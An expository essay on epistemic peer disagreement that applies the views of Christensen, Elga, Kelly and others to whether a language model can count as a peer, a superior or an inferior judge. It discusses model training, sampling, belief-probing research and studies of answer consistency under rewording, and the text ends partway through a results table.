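# Epistemic peerhood and whether a language model can be anyone's peer

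## What peer disagreement is and what a language model is

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are in an equally good position to judge it. Usually this means that they have equally good evidence and are equally likely to judge correctly, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. They mostly use the notion to ask what a person should do on finding that a peer disagrees. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem, because people ask them questions they already have a view on and often get a different answer. How much that answer should change a person's view depends on what kind of judge, if any, a language model is.

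### The restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example. Five people at dinner agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Everyone can see the bill. Two friends in the group, Ana and Ben, each work out the shares in their heads. Ana gets $43 and Ben gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, Ben was right as often as Ana. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had more wine than the other, and both felt as sure as usual while calculating.

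Christensen thinks Ana should lower her confidence in $43 and raise her confidence in $45 until the two are roughly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that this does not mean believing the shares are $44. She also need not be exactly 50% confident in each sum, since both could be wrong. The same article describes two students who often disagree over mathematics homework. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Given that record, a sensible student would be 40% confident in each answer and 20% confident that both are wrong.

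Ana has reason to become less confident in her answer because people sometimes make mistakes in mental arithmetic and rarely notice them at the time. Since she and Ben got different answers to the same sum, at least one of them made a mistake, and nothing Ana knows suggests that it was Ben rather than her. Christensen compares the case to two watches of the same make with equally good records, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. The owner of the first watch learns that one of them is wrong, but the fact that she is wearing the first doesn't help her tell which.

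Unlike a watch, Ana can check her own working, but the fact that it looks right to her shouldn't make her favour her own answer. If asked before the bill arrived, she would have said that she and Ben were equally likely to have made the mistake if they came to disagree. She also knew then that in any such disagreement her own working would look convincing to her. Now it does, and Ben's looks convincing to him, so she has learned nothing that should change her earlier answer.

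If the $45 comes from a child who is just learning arithmetic instead of Ben, Ana can stay with $43. Christensen thinks her real reason is what she already believed about the child's arithmetic and her own, though she might explain it by saying "it's $43, so the child is wrong". By the same reasoning, if the $45 comes from an accountant who rarely makes mistakes on sums like this, Ana should mostly believe $45.

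How much Ana should revise her view can depend on the answer Ben gives as well as on how reliable he is. Suppose Ben, still Ana's equal, announces that the shares are $450 each, which is more than the whole bill. Ana hardly needs to revise her view, because she has a common-sense check (no share can exceed the total) that is much safer than mental arithmetic, and Ben has evidently not made it. A case from Christensen shows that being very sure would not be enough. A friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the ticket carries three six-digit numbers whose sum is the entry. Ana adds them, finds no match with the winning number, and is about 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. Her friend adds them and says it won. Ana's confidence should now fall a long way, because both of them relied on the same fallible kind of addition.

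### Conciliatory, equal weight and steadfast views

On a conciliatory view, learning that a peer disagrees should make a person less confident. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, traces the whole dispute to whether Ana may rely on her own working about the bill when she assesses Ben's answer. Conciliatory philosophers say she may not, a rule they call the independence principle. Without it, Ana could argue that the shares are $43, that Ben is therefore wrong, and that she can ignore him. A layperson could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way. Conciliation can also move a person away from the peer's figure. If Ana is 92% confident, having already allowed for her own slips, and learns that Ben has reached 91% in much the same way, his verdict is a reason for her to go above 92%.

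The equal weight view is the strongest conciliatory view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011), which rejects the view, defines it as giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. This usually means averaging the two peers' credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, so peers with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 should both end at 0.5. The best-known argument for the view is in *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007). Ana and a friend, who are equally skilled, judge a long series of horse races without being told the results. Suppose that each time they disagreed, Ana could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and she would conclude that she was much the better judge without having learned a single result. Elga plausibly calls this absurd.

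On a steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep her confidence even though a peer disagrees. Some defenders appeal to self-trust, since she can weigh the disagreement only with her own faculties. Others appeal to private evidence, such as an insight she cannot put into words. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the peer has faculties and private insights too. The steadfast and conciliatory camps are closer than their names suggest. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, observe that nobody defends ignoring peers in every case, and most opponents of conciliation agree with Christensen about the restaurant case. They resist extending its lesson to harder questions, where there is a lot of messy evidence.

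Kelly resists the equal weight view because it can ignore what the shared evidence supports. If the evidence in fact supports 0.2, averaging still moves the peers with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5. It would do the same if the evidence supported 0.8 or anything else, so the evidence is "completely swamped" by facts about who believes what. In a second case, the evidence supports 0.3, but the two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They average their credences to 0.8, which seems to count as reasonable on the equal weight view. Kelly takes a position somewhere between the two camps. He concludes that the evidence and the opinions should both count, so the peer who read the evidence correctly should move less.

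Christensen replies that meeting a peer halfway is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and was never meant to repair earlier mistakes. The pair at 0.8 have responded properly to each other but are still unreasonable, because they misread the original evidence. This reply seems to answer the worst of the objection to the equal weight view, but it means the view no longer settles what a person should believe all things considered. Kelly's advice is hard to follow in practice, since the person who misread the evidence usually feels just like the person who read it correctly.

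### What peer status decides

Elga's full statement of the equal weight view covers more than peers. Ana should set aside her working on the disputed question and ask how likely she would have thought it that she would be right, if she and this adviser came to disagree in these circumstances. That figure is how confident she should be once the disagreement is real:

P_after(I am right) = P_before(I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances C)

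The figure is 50% for a peer, below 50% (perhaps 10%) for an epistemic superior such as the accountant, and well above 50% for an epistemic inferior such as the child. Suppose Ana knows that Ben cannot think straight in hot weather, and is 80% confident in advance that if they disagreed on a hot day, the mistake would be his. When they do disagree on a hot day, she should be 80% confident that he is mistaken. So rating someone as a peer, a superior or an inferior already fixes how far one should move on hearing that they disagree. Some philosophers go further and think one should drop one's own reasons altogether and adopt a superior's verdict. The rating can also vary by question. Elga notes that one might count a friend as a peer in arithmetic but as something less on euthanasia.

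Elga does not explain how to arrive at the rating. He says he has no substantive answer, because judging the abilities of weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours is a huge problem that differs from one field to the next. This hardly matters when rating a friend of many years, but it is most of the difficulty in rating a language model. The place to start is how the model produces an answer.

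### How a language model is trained and how it answers

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). For example, after "To be or not to", the token "be" should get the highest probability (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

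In pretraining, developers run the network over text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. Some of the material is synthetic data, which computers generate. Anthropic lists it among the training data for Claude Fable 5, alongside public internet material and public and private datasets. Pretraining yields a base model that continues text well but is poor at following requests. If someone asks it to split a restaurant bill, it might write three more exam questions in the same style instead of answering.

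Post-training makes the model usable. Developers first train it further on sample prompts with good responses. People then rank alternative responses, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kind more likely. Grading can shape conduct as well as skill. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor partly because of changes to grading. Human ranking rewards the answers people like, even when they are wrong, whereas checked tasks reward correct answers.

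A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model can judge anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot be judging because it only predicts the next word. The inference overlooks post-training, and it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point does not show that models judge, but it does mean that one has to study the trained model to find out.

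When someone asks a question, the weights normally stay fixed. The model works from them and from the context window, the stretch of tokens it can take into account at once. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, the whole window holds nearly 800,000 words. The window can hold the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. It can also hold passages that a search program has found and inserted, a technique called retrieval. Many models accept images too, and many can operate tools such as a web browser or a calculator. A model with these additions could take a photograph of Ana's bill and pass the sum to a calculator instead of doing the arithmetic itself. But if it misread a smudged 8 as a 3, the calculator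 would divide the wrong total.

The last step is sampling, in which a program draws a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Suppose that at the decisive point in the answer about the bill the probabilities are 0.7 for "43", 0.2 for "45" and 0.1 for "44". If you ask the same question ten times, about seven of the answers will be $43. A setting called temperature changes these odds without changing the network's weights. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The chance of "43" rises to about 0.91 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.52 at T = 2.

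Ben gave one answer and stood by it, but a model may give $43 on one run and $45 on the next. Millière and Buckner add that its outputs can change with the wording of the prompt. Counting its answers over many runs is not a straightforward way to measure its confidence, because the counts depend on the temperature setting, which the user may have chosen. Ana has to decide which of the model's outputs to treat as its opinion before she can ask how much weight that opinion deserves.

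### Four possible verdicts

Philosophers have already begun to consider machines in Ben's role. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and may count as both a scientific instrument and an expert. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) credits them with the idea of peer disagreement with a machine, in which neither side should win automatically and each side's reliability in the relevant field should count. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that a model's output may be indistinguishable from a human judgment, but the mechanism that generates it is not a form of judgment.

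That leaves four ways to classify a language model, and the right one may differ from question to question. It may be a peer, whose answer should count as much as the user's own. It may be a superior, so much better placed to answer that the user should move most of the way to its view. It may be an inferior, like the child at the restaurant, whose answer should shift the user's view very little. Or it may be an aggregator, which summarises many people's judgments and adds none of its own, in which case the notion of a peer does not apply.

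## How philosophers define an epistemic peer

Philosophers' definitions all count Ana and Ben as peers on the restaurant bill, because the two match in every respect. The case therefore can't show which respects matter. The definitions give different results only when two people know different things, or reason in different ways, and still do equally well.

### The main definitions

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly credits the term to Gary Gutting, who in 1982 applied it to people who are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". An epistemic virtue is a trait that helps a person find the truth. Gutting's list covers people's traits as thinkers but not the evidence they have seen. Read literally, it makes two equally sharp and honest historians peers about why Truman dropped the atomic bomb, even if only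 one of them has been to the archives.

Kelly adds the evidence. On this definition, two people are peers on a question if and only if they meet two conditions:

- they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it;
- they are equal in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

The conditions correspond to the two kinds of advantage that Kelly thinks one judge can have over another. One person may have seen more evidence or studied the same evidence more carefully. Or one may be better at weighing the evidence, as a detached reader is often a better judge of a book than its author.

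Christensen's 2007 paper loosens the standard. It never defines "epistemic peer", as Sherman (2015) points out in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*. According to its abstract, the paper concerns people who have "roughly" the same evidence and seem "roughly" as likely to react to it correctly. The second part is about how often people get the right answer, whereas Gutting and Kelly had listed traits of character and intellect.

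Elga defines a peer without using the lists. Under this definition, Ana counts Ben as a peer on a claim they are about to judge if she thinks that, if they disagree about it, each of them is equally likely to be mistaken. Elga admits that this usage is nonstandard and defends it with an example. Suppose Ana thinks that if she and Ben disagree about some claim, Ben will probably be the one who is mistaken. It would be odd for her to call him her peer on that claim, even if she thinks he is as intelligent, honest and well informed as anyone she knows.

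*More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent defence of conciliation, defines accuracy peers as people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs about a question, and contrasts them with people who are equally well placed to have rational beliefs about it. For example, two copy-editors might check the same article under a style guide that usually allows only one correction per mistake, and one might find 76 mistakes while the other finds 70. At least one of them must be wrong, but on some theories of rationality both could be reasonable because they started from different assumptions. The definition of accuracy peers doesn't specify how to measure how well placed someone is, but either Kelly's list or Elga's probabilities could be used.

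### Where the definitions differ

Some of the differences are minor. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on disagreement, for example, adds that peers must match in time spent on the question and freedom from distraction. Sherman thinks two other differences matter more.

Definitions of an epistemic peer differ on whether peers need the same evidence or only equally good evidence. In 2010, Catherine Elgin required the same evidence, along with the same reasoning abilities, training and background assumptions. Suppose two doctors have read different but equally large and careful trials of a drug. They are not peers by Elgin's standard, but they could be if equally good evidence is enough.

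Definitions also differ on whether peers must match on each factor, such as evidence and skill at interpreting it, or only overall. If one doctor has better evidence and the other is better at interpreting evidence, they don't match on each factor, but they may be equally likely to reach the right diagnosis. Sherman reads Gutting as requiring a match on each factor and Elga as requiring only an overall match, and finds Kelly and Christensen ambiguous.

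Definitions also differ on whether peerhood is a fact about two people or an opinion that one of them holds. Kelly defines being a peer, whereas Elga deliberately defines counting someone as one. The two can differ when evidence is misleading. If Ben's old exam papers got mixed up with a weaker student's, Ana might reasonably think him careless when he is in fact as good as she is. Elga thinks she is then reasonable to act on her mistaken assessment. This seems right about what Ana should believe, since she can respond only to what she has reason to think about Ben.

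Kelly says that peerhood varies from one subject to another, because a person's objectivity and thoughtfulness do, but does not say how to divide up the subjects. Pasnau, in *Veiled Disagreement* (2014), argues for dividing them as finely as one's information allows. Someone who gets 90% of arithmetic problems right might get 98% of word problems and only 60% of graphing problems. If the dispute is about a graph, the 60% is the figure to compare with the other person's record on graphs. The one limit Pasnau sets is that Ana can't narrow the subject down to the very sum in dispute and rate Ben by whether he got it right, because she could tell only by assuming her own answer.

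Gelfert (2011) complains in *Who is an epistemic peer?* that existing definitions tend to build in an answer about how peers should respond to disagreement. Elga's seems the plainest example. Once Ana grants that she and Ben are equally likely to be mistaken if they disagree, she needs very little further argument to move to 50% when they do. Kelly's definition leaves much more open. It is consistent with Kelly's 2005 argument that a person who has thoroughly examined the evidence may keep her belief even though a peer strongly disagrees.

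I don't think the charge defeats Elga's definition, because people who would have argued about how to treat a peer can argue instead about whom to count as one. But it does mean that two philosophers can agree that "peers deserve equal weight" and still disagree about almost every actual case. Gelfert proposes that peers should be comparably aware of the character and limits of their own knowledge. By that standard, two people with identical records would not be peers if only one of them knows when she is guessing.

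### Whether anyone has a peer

Some philosophers argue that people must suspend judgment about a great deal, because one must do so when an acknowledged peer disagrees, and peers often disagree about religion, politics and philosophy. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem? or A Good Peer is Hard to Find*, disputes that such peers are common. King takes the literature to require that peers have the same evidence and be equally disposed to respond to it properly. For the disagreement to matter, each must also have good reason to think that they both meet these conditions.

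King starts with the narrowest account of evidence, on which only arguments count. Even on this account, two specialists who trained at similar schools, publish on the same problem and have discussed it at conferences will each know some arguments that the other does not. To describe two philosophers with the same evidence, King has to imagine a pair who read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences, and log their hours of study until the logs match, which hardly anyone does. If evidence also includes experiences and intuitions, even doing all this is not enough, because telling someone about an experience doesn't give them the experience.

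Equal skill is hard to find as well. For King, the relevant skill is reliability, which depends on many things, including logical ability, care, eyesight and background beliefs. If Smith trusts a tabloid and Jones trusts a better newspaper, Jones will more often be right on the matters both papers cover, even if both men read both papers. King allows that strengths can offset each other, so a scientist who is better at logic may be as reliable as one who is better at reading instruments. But people seldom have track records that would show this. King concludes that acknowledged peers are rare on any fairly complex question, though they may be common among beginners or in disputes about the rules of tic-tac-toe.

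Pasnau considers a version of the worry that arises when subjects are divided finely. If Ana and Ben have to be equally reliable on this kind of sum, on this day and at this hour, exact equality seems very unlikely. Pasnau answers that peerhood depends on expected reliability, meaning the reliability Ana has reason to expect of each of them given the little she knows. It is enough that she has no good reason to think either of them more reliable, even if she can't establish that they are exactly equal, and people are often in that position.

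Philosophers usually reply to the scarcity argument that equality need only be rough. Kelly compares this rough equality to being the same height. By a strict enough measure no two people are the same height, but in ordinary conversation plenty of people count as the same height. King answers that people are often nowhere near equal on complex questions, so only a very lenient standard would make them peers. King also argues that small differences can be decisive. Suppose two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence in a murder case except one clue, which only Holmes has and which proves the defendant guilty. They are peers by a relaxed standard, yet Holmes should obviously not move halfway towards Mason's verdict of innocence.

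The detective example is a problem for definitions that require roughly equal evidence, but not for Elga's, because Holmes will not think he is as likely as Mason to be mistaken if he knows that he alone has the crucial clue. Sherman therefore replies instead that peers need only be equally good overall. Two experts may have read different studies, and one may be quicker while the other has more experience, but they can still be so close in overall credibility that the difference is trivial or too small to detect. Sherman concedes that King is right about peers with the same evidence and calls the rest of the dispute "largely semantic".

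King's argument works against the strict definitions, but even if peers are scarce, people can't ignore disagreement. Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who disagree about socialised healthcare. Each surely has some evidence that the other lacks, but this gives neither of them a reason to rate the other lower. To do that, one friend would need independent grounds for thinking that her unshared evidence is decisive or that her skills suit the question better. King comes close to the same conclusion. He finds it plausible that a person is not rational in keeping her belief if she knows that someone disagrees and has no reason to think herself better placed than that person.

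### Disagreeing with strangers

Ana often knows almost nothing about the person who disagrees with her. Sherman calls such people unconfirmed peers, since Ana can neither identify them as peers nor rule them out. In *Peer-Hood*, Vulich (2011) argues that she should treat them as peers because this raises the proportion of her beliefs that are true. According to Vulich, she can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that rethinking a question is an implausibly good way to find the truth.

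Suppose Ana has 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. A stranger disputes 20 of them and is right about 10. If Ana suspends judgment on all 20, she keeps 80 beliefs, of which 70 are true, so the proportion of her beliefs that are true rises from 80% to 87.5%. If the stranger is right about only 5 of the 20, suspending judgment still raises the proportion, to 65 out of 80, or about 81%. Yet in this case the stranger is clearly the worse judge, and Ana has given up 15 true beliefs to get rid of 5 false ones. A higher proportion of true beliefs is a real gain, but it is weak evidence that the stranger deserves equal weight.

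Sherman objects to any blanket presumption about whether strangers are peers. People who presume that strangers are peers will overrate some and underrate others, and people who trust themselves by default will often underrate everyone else. Sherman would have Ana ask herself whether she thinks she or the stranger is more likely to be right, and if so, why. If she sees no difference, or can't justify her explanation of it, she should treat the stranger as a peer. If a passer-by tells a trained philosopher that Socrates wrote the *Iliad*, the philosopher can justify giving the remark little weight by citing years of study that most passers-by lack.

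### The independence principle

Ana could also explain the difference between herself and a stranger by saying, "He disagrees with me, and I'm right." The independence principle is meant to rule this out. In Christensen's formulation, when a person assesses someone else's opinion to decide whether to change her own, she must not rely on the reasoning behind her initial opinion. Without a rule like this, disagreeing with Ana would itself lower Ben's rating, and people would stop being peers almost as soon as they disagreed.

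Under the principle, Ana sets aside her own calculation of the bill but can still use other things she knows about Ben. Elga compares this to asking someone what she thinks of a celebrity, setting aside what the tabloids say. Even if she has read the tabloids, she can answer from whatever else she knows. Similarly, Ana can consider how much coffee she and Ben have each drunk, whether they had scratch paper, and how confident each of them was. If she knows that Ben often forgets to carry his 1s, she can also consider whether the sum involves a lot of carrying.

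It is harder to say how much she should set aside. Pasnau imagines Anna and Tommy giving different answers to a word problem on a test. Anna set up an equation and solved it, while Tommy chooses option c whenever he sees a word problem. Once Anna learns this, she should plainly stop counting him as a peer, yet Elga tells her to set aside the detailed reasoning. Pasnau suggests that she use a veil of ignorance, a device from political philosophy, and imagine knowing every detail of both arguments but not which of the two people she is. She can then see that solving the equation is the better method, without favouring it because it is hers.

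Kelly raises a different objection, which *More Hope for Conciliationism* retells with a colleague who denies that the 14th-century plague pandemic ever happened. We would naturally dismiss him because the evidence that it did is overwhelming, but the principle seems to forbid using that evidence. Christensen replies that a denial this strange is more likely explained by something like a joke or a lost bet than by an honest mistake, and that one can see this without appealing to the evidence about the plague. *More Hope for Conciliationism* instead narrows the principle so that it excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If the two are peers only on common historical knowledge, a person who has also read a detailed article about the plague may rely on that article. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear where common knowledge ends.

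A few philosophers reject the principle outright. According to Pasnau, David Enoch thinks that a person may give a peer's view less weight simply because it is false, since the alternative is general scepticism. Others doubt that people can always follow the principle. Elga concedes that when two friends disagree about abortion and nearly every related issue, they have nothing definite left to rate each other by once they set those issues aside. In *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, Martin argues more generally that one can assess an opponent's ability to know something only where both sides already agree, at least tacitly, about what would justify a belief about it. The principle seems to me sound where the parties share a standard, as they do for sums and for predictions that either come true or don't, but much less useful where they share none.

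### A reader, a beekeeper and a language model

Clara has read nearly everything published about honeybee disease and has never opened a hive. Dev has kept bees for thirty years and reads very little. Every autumn they each predict which of the colonies in their valley will survive the winter. Clara works from inspection sheets that list hive weights and mite counts, while Dev opens the hives and looks. Over several years they have made predictions about 200 colonies, with these results:

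| Outcome | Colonies |
|---|---|
| Both right | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 |
| Only Clara right | 30 |
| Only Dev right | 30 |

Each has been right 150 times, or 75% of the time. When they disagreed, each was right half the time. Now Clara predicts that a colony will survive and Dev predicts that it will die. If this colony is otherwise like the earlier ones, they should count each other as peers by Elga's definition, and each should be about 50% confident that it will survive.

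Clara and Dev are not peers by Kelly's definition, because they are not equally familiar with the same evidence and arguments. Clara knows studies that Dev has never heard of, and Dev has noticed things about these hives that no inspection sheet records. Requiring only rough equality wouldn't make them peers, since their evidence barely overlaps. One could stretch Kelly's wording to cover people who know different but equally valuable things, and Sherman's reading of it would allow this. But the stretched version loses the definition's distinctive requirement that peers share the same evidence and arguments, which prevents them from attributing a disagreement to something that only one of them has seen. Clara and Dev may well disagree for that reason.

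Elga's definition is more useful to Clara if she wants to know how much weight to give Dev's prediction. She would be foolish to disregard someone who is right as often as she is because he reaches his predictions in a different way. Kelly's definition has an advantage when nobody has recorded who was right, since people can still compare what they have read and how carefully they think.

Elga's and Kelly's definitions conflict even more sharply if a language model replaces Clara. Its developers have trained it on far more text than Clara could read in a lifetime, but it has never observed a hive. If it matches Dev's record on the 200 colonies and is right in half of their disagreements, it counts as his peer on this question under Elga's definition but not under Kelly's, because the difference in their evidence is far too large to ignore the way we might ignore an inch of difference in height.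 It is also hard to say whether a model has the thoughtfulness that Kelly requires or the honesty on Gutting's list, but Dev can count its mistakes without settling that question.

Most people who consult a model have no record of 200 colonies to judge it by, so for them it is an unconfirmed peer. The independence principle limits the reasons they may use to discount its predictions. If the model predicts that the colony will survive, Dev may discount that prediction because he found the queen dead this morning, which the model had no way of knowing, but not merely because he is sure the colony will die.

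Elga's definition still assumes that each party has a view that could be mistaken, and accuracy peerhood is explicitly defined in terms of beliefs. A model can print the words "this colony will survive", but that doesn't settle whether it believes them.

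## Whether a peer must hold beliefs

When two parties disagree, they normally believe things that can't both be true. Ana, for example, believes that the shares of the bill are $43, and Ben believes that they are $45. If a language model prints "$45" but believes nothing about the bill, Ana seems to have nobody to disagree with, and so no peer, however good the model is at arithmetic. This argument assumes that models have no beliefs and that a peer must have some, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

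### The case against belief

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that models have no beliefs because of the way they produce text. It describes a model's output as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities learned in training. Settings such as temperature change how far the walk strays from the most likely path, but nothing in the procedure refers to truth. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so the paper treats invented facts as part of normal operation. If a model gives the same answer every time, this shows only that the probability is concentrated on that answer. The paper also holds that search tools and databases make the system more convincing without adding to its knowledge.

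An article in Scientific American similarly claims that a model cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world. Models that can run code or open web pages can now do the last of these. Such a model can write a program, run it, find an error and correct it, though critics can still deny that the correction revises a belief.

The random-walk description is accurate, but it leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a high probability to the right share for almost any restaurant bill. The training text can't contain every possible bill, so the network must be doing something equivalent to adding and dividing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about truth. Evolution selected humans for reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some areas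 as a by-product. A network trained to predict text might likewise come to separate true sentences from false ones because this helps it predict. They present this as a hypothesis worth testing and accept that it may be false.

### Understanding and accountability

Other critics accept that AI systems can be very accurate but think that expertise requires more. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an expert needs understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. A notice from the University of Zurich's bioethics institute, IBME's *New Publication*, summarises their view as allowing AI only "weak authority" in certain contexts. They do think that a person who uses an AI system properly can form a hybrid with it that can be an expert. Boisseau (2026) also rejects the analogy with human experts, though Majszak and Sartori reply that the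 analogy was only meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust.

DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but not a credible ordinary testifier, such as a neighbour who mentions that the main road is closed. DuVall also examines three philosophical accounts of understanding and concludes that models satisfy none of them.

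Understanding matters less for peerhood than for expertise, since Ana and Ben can be peers on a sum without understanding anything deep about arithmetic. It could still matter to Dev, the beekeeper. If a model has learned which mite counts go with dead colonies but not why, its predictions may fail when a new parasite arrives. Dev would then have a good reason not to rely on its old track record, because the model is likely to make more mistakes. He could have that reason whether or not he thinks the model has beliefs.

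Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, offers two arguments against treating models as authorities. The first is that a model's outputs are not reliable signs of the truth if they are "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Rico Hauswald, the philosopher whom Mizrahi is criticising, replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" That is a fair question, because a system with no concern for truth can still be accurate if its developers select it for accuracy, as they do when they train models on problems with checkable answers.

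Mizrahi's second argument is that models can't take responsibility or answer for what they produce. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue similarly in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Being answerable makes people more careful, but if it makes Ben more accurate, his track record will reflect that, so Ana doesn't need to count it again.

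Suppose Ana finds a napkin with the bill worked out and "$45" written on it. She knows that one of her friends wrote it and that all of them are as good at arithmetic as she is, but nobody will admit to it. She should lose as much confidence in her own answer of $43 as if Ben had told her $45. Taking someone's word in the full sense may require that they take responsibility for it, but an answer that nobody takes responsibility for can still show Ana that she has probably made a mistake.

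### The case for belief

*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out what it calls the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. Many models can name the capital of France, so people naturally say that they know it. Knowledge is belief that is true and well supported, so these models have beliefs. A sceptic will reply that people also say a calculator knows the square root of two, and that this doesn't show it has beliefs.

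The paper then explains why representing the world is not enough for belief. A man who is a poor cook may imagine that he is a superb one without making a mistake. If he believes it, his belief is defective because it is false, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. Similarly, a model might represent a colony as surviving the winter only as part of a story. To believe that the colony will survive, the model would need a state that is defective if the colony dies.

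In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then argue that such abilities come only as part of a network of mental states that includes beliefs.

They also reject two common objections. The first is that a model is "just" a text predictor. This is essentially the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. To support the "just", a sceptic would have to show that text prediction explains everything a model does without appeal to understanding or belief, and nobody has shown this. The second treats a model's strange mistakes as proof that it has no mind, but children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

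Both replies seem right, but they only remove reasons for doubt. Someone who thinks ChatGPT merely appears to understand won't accept "it understood my question" as an observation. Cappelen and Dever argue at length that such remarks are neither loose talk nor pretence, but their case works only if that argument succeeds.

Functional accounts of belief give the two sides something to test, because they hold that a state is a belief because of what it does. Evidence produces it, it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and it guides what the believer says and does. Cappelen and Dever say that their argument does not presuppose functionalism. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. This test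 seems too easy, since a program that answers every question about a colony with "the colony will survive" would pass.

### Tests for belief-like states

Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering a choice of bets. If Dev would rather have a dollar if the colony survives than a dollar if it dies, he thinks survival more likely. A model can't collect its winnings, and it may not care about money, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside it instead. Researchers would look for an internal marker that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. The marker would count as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

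- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and stays the same when the wording changes. If it marks "the colony will survive" as true, it should mark "the colony will not survive" as false and "the colony will not die" as true.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for bees, cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in working out what to say.

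To find such a marker, researchers train a probe, a separate program that predicts whether a sentence is true from the network's internal numbers as it processes the sentence. In one early study, a probe's predictions were correct more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. The set contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probe had detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Even a better probe might detect whether most Westerners believe a sentence instead of whether it is true. These failures don't show that models lack beliefs, since the probes may have missed the right marker. Cappelen and Dever doubt that this kind of research can reveal a model's mental states at all.

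Researchers can test whether a model uses its information, without examining its internals, by checking whether its answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives one hive's weight as 18 kg and another's as 12 kg, but then picks the second as heavier. It has not used its own figures. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that, in comparisons of this kind, models can know the relevant facts and still choose by a shortcut.

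A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what it used to reach its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested models with misleading details about people, such as a claim that the astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. In 71 cases, or 19.6% of those compared, the same model gave opposite answers under two versions of the test. The reasoning in these pairs was 5.6 times as similar as reasoning about randomly paired items. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning didn't affect the answers, because two passages about the same person would resemble each other anyway. When the researchers read five of the pairs from GPT-4o, they found that the reasoning differed in a way that made sense, because the model cited specific facts in one version and wrote that it didn't know in the other.

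### How often rewording changes the answer

Coherence is the easiest condition to check without examining a model's internals. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked models each question in several wordings. The table gives results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Right on original wording | Right on every wording |
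|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% |
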